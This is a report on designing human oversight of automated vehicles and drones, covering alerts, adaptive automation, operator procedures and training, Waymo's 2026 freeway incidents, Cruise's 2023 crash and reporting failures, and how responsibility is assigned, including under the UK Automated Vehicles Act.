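Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and showing the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit, but the car failed in all six events, so by Lee and See's standard a display that increases trust in the car is a reason for concern. On this evidence, the boxes alone seem the better choice for a Level 2 car. They help only a driver who is looking, so they can't replace driver monitoring.

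### Automation that changes its own role

The division of work can also change during a mission. With adjustable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task or take it back. With adaptive automation, the software makes the change, for example when it estimates that the operator is overloaded. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reports a meta-analysis in which adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. However, each automatic change also changes the mode, and the operator might miss it.

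*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the operator's consent matters. Twenty-four US Army aviators used a simple simulator in which they had to track a moving target, answer radio calls, balance fuel tanks and watch for warning lights, all at the same time. When the software estimated that the workload was too high, it picked one of these tasks to automate. One version took over the task without the aviator's consent, while the other recommended the change and let the aviator decide. Each aviator used both versions, with and without a panel explaining what the automation was doing and why.

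In a study by Vogl and colleagues, aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when the system asked for their consent to a change than when it forced the change. An explanation panel increased their workload, although the researchers had predicted a decrease. Asking for consent without showing the panel worked best, and forcing a change while showing it worked worst. The researchers recommend asking for consent by default and providing explanations on demand.

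The tasks differed, which may explain why this result and Mercado's seem to conflict. Mercado's participants were choosing between two plans, and the explanation was about that choice. The aviators had to watch the panel in addition to four other things.

An automated system cannot always get the operator's consent before it acts. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has to act without it because the pilot may be unconscious. A reasonable rule is for the system to ask when there is time for an answer, and otherwise to act, tell the operator immediately and allow an override.

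### False alarms and too many alerts

Most warnings of rare events are false, even from a good detector. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 close encounters would end in a collision if nobody acted. A warning system detects 99% of those and sounds by mistake in 1% of the others:

- Real warnings: 1 × 0.99 = about 1
- False warnings: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100

Only about 1% of the warnings are real. A less sensitive system would give fewer false alarms but miss more collisions.

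False alarms can do more harm than missed detections. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who tracked a target while an imperfect automated aid monitored a system for faults. Performance suffered more when the aid tended to give false alarms than when it tended to miss faults. False alarms made people respond less to the alarm and also rely less on the aid when it was silent.

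Drivers can switch off a warning that annoys them. In 2016 IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane departure warning and similar systems were on in only 51%. Annoyance probably explains the difference, though the count alone doesn't prove it.

Even accurate alerts can overwhelm people. After an engine burst on a Qantas A380 in November 2010, the aircraft's computer displayed more than 40 messages in the first minute. The five pilots in the cockpit took about 50 minutes to work through the procedures, and they landed safely. Many of the messages resulted from the same damage. Grouping messages by cause and sorting them by deadline would help an operator. Graded alarms, which separate "possibly too high" from "too high," have outperformed on-off alarms in some experiments.

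### Product names

A buyer usually learns a system's name before seeing any of its displays. In a survey published in 2019, IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of five Level 2 systems and asked what they thought was safe to do while using them. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot," compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

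In a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, researchers introduced the same system to some people as "AutonoDrive" and to others as "DriveAssist." In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the car sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group's training had also emphasized what the system could do, while the DriveAssist group's had emphasized its limits, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

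Owners are influenced by more than a system's name. In the IIHS survey of regular users, owners with Super Cruise were more comfortable treating their cars as self-driving than owners with Autopilot, although the name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation. Choosing a good name is still an easy improvement. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading.

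### Redesigning a drone operator's screen

Suppose one operator supervises four search drones. Interference blocks satellite navigation on Drone 3, which keeps flying by its motion sensors. Its position error grows by about 1 meter per second. The drone is flying 90 meters from the edge of an airport's closed airspace and parallel to it, so it could cross the edge in about 90 seconds.

On the original screen, Drone 3's label stays green because the autopilot is still on. Five technical messages appear in a shared list within ten seconds, each with the same beep that signals a completed photograph.

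| What the operator needs to know | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | "AUTO" | "Flying itself without satellite navigation" |
| Where the drone is | A sharp dot on the map | A growing circle that covers its possible positions |
| What it will do next | Nothing | Its path for the next two minutes, with the airport boundary |
| How serious the uncertainty is | "POS CONF 0.62" | "Could enter airport airspace in 90 seconds" |
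| What the operator can do | Nothing | "Turn away" and "Land now" buttons |
| What happens without an answer | Nothing | "Will turn away in 60 seconds" |

The new screen replaces the five beeps with one distinct alert and moves Drone 3 to the top of the list, so the operator is less likely to overlook it. The operator can still see the technical messages by pressing a "Why?" button. "Turn away" and "Land now" each work the same way for every drone in every mode, which avoids the problem with the Predator's lever.

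The redesign still fails if the interference sends false satellite signals instead of blocking real ones. The software might then show a small circle, indicating high certainty, in the wrong place. A live camera picture beside the map would let the operator spot a mismatch, such as a river where the map shows a road, but only if the operator thinks to compare the two.

A trial of the two screens should therefore include faults the software detects, faults it misses and false alarms. It should measure how many problems operators miss, how long they take to respond and how often they intervene unnecessarily. Asking operators which screen they trust more would not show which is better.

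## What operating procedures, training and responsibility must cover

A clear alert is useful only if someone on duty is responsible for answering it and has the authority to act. Before deploying an automated vehicle, an organization must assign that responsibility and authority, and decide what happens when the vehicle fails and who is accountable for the result. The Defense Science Board reported that the US military skipped much of this work in Iraq and Afghanistan.

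### Mapping the work before dividing it

Suppose a mountain rescue team has always searched with people on foot and a borrowed helicopter, and now buys a drone. The drone flies search lines by itself and flags warm shapes in its thermal images. The team should start by listing what everyone does now, including work nobody has written down. For example, a helicopter crew that spots a missing hiker may also notice that the stream below is in flood, and tell the ground team which bank to approach from. If the drone reports only a position, the ground team would no longer get that advice, and might not realize it until someone reached the wrong bank.

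The team can then divide the work separately for each phase of the search.

| Phase | Drone software | People | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Calculates search lines and flying time | Search manager chooses the area | Which slopes are too wooded for the camera |
| Search | Flies the lines and flags warm shapes | Reviewer checks each flag | Picture, position and gaps in coverage |
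| Possible find | Hovers, then resumes its line | Reviewer orders a closer look | Battery time left and unfinished ground |
| Rescue | Holds its position above the hiker | Ground team chooses a route | Hazards between the team and the hiker |
| Lost radio link | Climbs, waits and flies home | Operator warns the helicopter crew | A return route agreed before takeoff |

### Why the tasks depend on each other

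In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues argued that designers should consider how tasks depend on one another as well as who does each task. A dependency is unavoidable when one party can't do the work without the other, and optional when help would only make the work faster or more reliable.

The method starts with the abilities each step requires. The designer judges whether each possible performer could do the step alone, do it but not reliably, contribute with help, or couldn't do it at all. The designer also rates how much the other team members could help.

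The drone's software can flag warm shapes but sometimes mistakes a deer for a person, so it rates as able but unreliable. The reviewer can tell a deer from a person in a good picture but needs the drone to take one. A plan in which the software searches and the reviewer identifies is incomplete because it doesn't cover pictures that are too poor to judge.

The reviewer then needs the drone to leave its search line and make a lower pass. The drone needs enough battery to return to the line, the software has to store the point where the drone left it, and the search manager has to know that the sector is unfinished. If the software marks the whole sector as searched, the manager may send everyone to another valley.

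Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from dependencies like these. In the rescue they would mean:

- **Observability:** the reviewer can see where and when the camera took each picture, and the manager can see which ground it has missed.
- **Predictability:** the operator knows how long the drone will hover and where it will go next.
- **Directability:** the reviewer can order a lower pass with one command, without taking over the flying.

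In DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, 26 teams competed to make a simulated humanoid robot drive, walk and connect a hose. Johnson's team used the method and won. The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the team may have had better engineers and nobody tested the same team without it. The analysis is also laborious, since five team members and 40 steps require 200 ratings, so it makes sense to start with the steps where a mistake could kill someone.

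### Procedures for failures, including silent ones

A failure procedure should specify the sign of trouble, who responds, what they do first, and what happens if they don't. The rescue team's procedure for a lost link might be: "After 30 seconds without a signal, the drone climbs to 100 meters and flies home along the east ridge. The operator immediately tells the helicopter crew, who stay west of the stream until the operator sees the drone land." The helicopter crew works for another organization, so both organizations have to agree on the procedure and practice it together.

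Crews need a routine check for failures that trigger no alarm. For example, if mist on the lens of a search drone's thermal camera hides people's body heat, the drone may fly every line perfectly and still miss them. To catch this, a team member could stand on the first search line of every flight. If the software doesn't flag that person, the crew brings the drone back. The check takes a few minutes and tests the camera and the software under that night's conditions.

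Some procedures demand more attention than people can sustain. A rule that "the reviewer must watch the video at all times" gives the organization someone to blame when something is missed, but Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour. Changing reviewers every 30 minutes is more realistic, though it requires a second reviewer.

### Training and staffing for rare events

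Operators get little practice with emergencies in ordinary work. If the link fails once in 200 flights and an operator flies 50 times a year, the operator will experience one failure every four years on average. A drill every three months would let the operator practice handling a failure 16 times in those four years.

Training drills should vary the type of failure and when it occurs. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when it was unexpected. Pilots who always practice the same failure at the same point in the flight may mostly be learning how to handle that particular drill.

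In a 2014 experiment with 16 airline pilots, Casner's group also studied which skills fade. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do next. This suggests that drone operators need to practice diagnosis and decision-making as well as manual control.

Reviewers need practice at finding rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security agencies insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. The rescue team could insert old pictures of people into the reviewer's feed, provided the software identifies them as tests before anyone sends out a ground team.

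Staffing should match the busiest moment. An operator and a reviewer may be enough for the search, but once they find someone, they have to simultaneously keep the drone in place, guide the ground team by radio and keep the helicopter clear. A third person on call would be idle on most nights. Waymo had the same staffing problem on a much larger scale during the San Francisco power cut.

### Testing people and machines together

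The drone's supplier may know how often the software flags a person, but the rescue team needs to know how often it will reach the hiker. Suppose the software flags 90% of the people in view, the reviewer accepts 85% of those flags, and the ground team then finds the right spot 95% of the time:

- Whole team: 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 73%
- With software that flags 95%: 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 77%
- With a second look that raises the reviewer's 85% to 95%: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81%

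In this invented example, a button for ordering a second look helps more than better detection software. The percentages can also change when people and software work together. A reviewer who has just rejected 50 deer may reject the hiker too, and testing the software and the reviewer separately would not reveal this.

A small number of drills can rule out only high failure rates. If a crew handles 20 lost-link drills without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successful drills in a row. Few rescue teams could run that many, but a company with thousands of vehicles could.

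### Waymo's freeway incidents

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, even after the company changed its software and procedures. The spring incidents appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp closure signs | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its response to closures |
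| May 18 | Seven cars entered active work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area | National freeway pause, then a recall of 3,871 cars |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a closure | California freeway ban on November 11 |
| The next day | A car tried to pass a police traffic break | Also cited in the ban |
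| November 19 | – | Two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have known about them in advance. In the Bay Area, its cars drove between the cones. Waymo said the software failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the priority was wrong, better cameras would not correct it.

Waymo updated its software to recognize work zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. In its operations, the company improved how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. It began returning to freeways on June 25, according to the filing, although *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July.

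The description of Waymo's approved operating conditions in California did not narrow. According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), dated August 14, only the geographic area in that description had changed since March 2025.

The November 6 update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes," according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Sources disagree on whether the three cars entered the closure before or after this update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives November 9, citing the recall documents, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives November 5 for what seems to be the same incident, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The later date is more likely because the recall notice places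 the incident after the update. If so, the update failed to prevent another incursion three days later.

In the other November incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he knew to stay behind the police.

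California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones despite restrictions and corrective measures after the May incidents. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

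The order became public on November 17. Waymo also paused freeway trips elsewhere, so the pause covered all five areas where it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued its service on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

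Waymo's two recalls appear to cover the same 4,488 cars, its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed that recall, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

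Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall. With so few incidents, that record is compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident, so the DMV did not need to wait for a car to hit a road worker before acting.

Claims Journal reported that in November NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's earlier software update had failed to fix how its vehicles respond to stopped school buses, because most of the known violations came after the update.

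### What the car must handle and what needs coordination

Road agencies usually know about planned closures well in advance, so they can send the times and places to the companies. The US Department of Transportation supports a common data format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Suppose advance information misses 5% of closures and the car's sensors miss 2%. If these misses are independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of closures, or one in 1,000, compared with one in 50 for the sensors alone.

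The mistakes may not be independent. If a crew starts early and sets out only a few cones, the schedule could be wrong and the sensors could miss the work zone. The car therefore still has to recognize cones and slow down when unsure, even if its map shows an open lane.

A traffic break leaves no time for coordination between organizations. Even if a company answers an officer's call within the 30 seconds that California allows, a car at 65 mph travels about 870 meters in that time. Sierra Daily News reported that the state also lets local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Such a zone could help at a large fire, but an officer weaving across a freeway can't stop to set one up.

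Hogan sees the traffic break as part of a larger problem, that driving is a social activity and people improvise order when the normal rules stop working. This seems right for a stranger waving cars through a junction, whom the software might have good reason to ignore. But a traffic break requires less social understanding. A rule never to pass a police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on would cover most cases, and the company could test it with real patrol cars on a closed road.

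The intersection problem is also largely a software problem. If an officer signals a car to wait and a truck then blocks the car's view, the car should keep treating the signal as valid. A remote assistant could help if the wait became long, but the truck might block the assistant's view too.

The company has to coordinate its cars. After one human driver enters a closed lane by mistake, the next may well notice the cones, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. The first entry should therefore trigger an immediate block on that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet. Near Burlingame, this could have stopped the second and third cars if they arrived several minutes apart, but not if all three were driving close together.

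### Cruise's crash and its reports to regulators

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. Pulling over is usually a sensible minimal risk maneuver, but here it was far more dangerous than staying put. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. A safer procedure would keep the car still until someone had found out where the other person was, even if that meant blocking a lane.

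The company's reporting then failed too. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the next morning, according to a review Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff at that meeting planned to let a video show what had happened and did not mention the dragging aloud, but internet problems may have kept the officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

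The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of the crash. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. A procedure could have made it harder to leave events out of the account given to regulators. For example, one senior employee could have been responsible for giving them a complete written sequence of events, and another for checking it against the video. The engineers who investigate a crash should also attend the meeting with regulators, because they know what the car did.

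### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failures of a system that the operator barely controlled. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

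One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice in handling such a failure. Elish objected to accounts that focused on the pilots' errors and neglected the system that helped produce them.

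The main objection is that responsibility can disappear when too many people share it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap" because nobody could fully predict or control what they did. Naming a responsible person helps to close this gap and gives that person a strong reason to refuse an unsafe operation. US rules for small drones do this by making the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. The pilot also has final authority over the flight and may break the rules as far as an emergency requires.

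In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued for a stricter standard. A system should respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its behavior should be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their moral responsibility for it. That person may be a designer or manager rather than the operator. Listing someone on a duty roster would not meet this standard if that person could not affect the outcome.

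The fairness of holding someone responsible depends largely on whether they had the authority, information and time to do the job. This table applies that test to five cases.

| Person and duty | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver: prevent a crash | Full control of the car | A view of the road, but no useful alert | Probably enough for an attentive driver |
| Level 3 driver: take over on request | Full control of the car | A request, but an outdated picture of the traffic | Usually 10 seconds or more |
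| Waymo's agent in Austin: judge the bus's signals | The answer determined whether the car went | Only what the cameras showed | Seconds |
| Officer running a traffic break: hold back traffic | Legal authority, but no control of the car | No sign that the car has recognized the police | Seconds |
| Cruise's managers: tell regulators the facts | Full | A complete video | Hours |

Blaming Cruise's managers is straightforward because they had everything they needed. At the other extreme, the traffic officer has a duty to stop a car that may not recognize the order. If that car hit a road worker, it would be unfair to blame the officer.

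Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, is a harder case for Elish's argument. She deserved some of the blame, because she could have braked but was looking at her phone. But Uber's decisions had also made the crash more likely, and the main problem was that only she faced criminal charges.

Courts can divide responsibility more evenly. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

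### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a legal division of responsibility for Great Britain. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver used in most crash comparisons.

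Each authorized car has a company that is responsible for how it drives. If the car needs a person who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as insurance. When a car has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The immunity can end after a Level 3 car issues a "transition demand," the Act's name for a takeover request. The demand must be noticeable and give the person enough time to take control. Once that time runs out, the person is legally responsible as a driver again, whether or not they have taken over. The law therefore gives people time to meet this duty, but only if regulators set the period for slow drivers as well as average ones.

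The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. That would cover conduct like Cruise's more directly than a general law on false statements does. A separate 2018 law covers compensation. The insurer first pays someone injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

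Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no driver in Britain has the new immunity yet.
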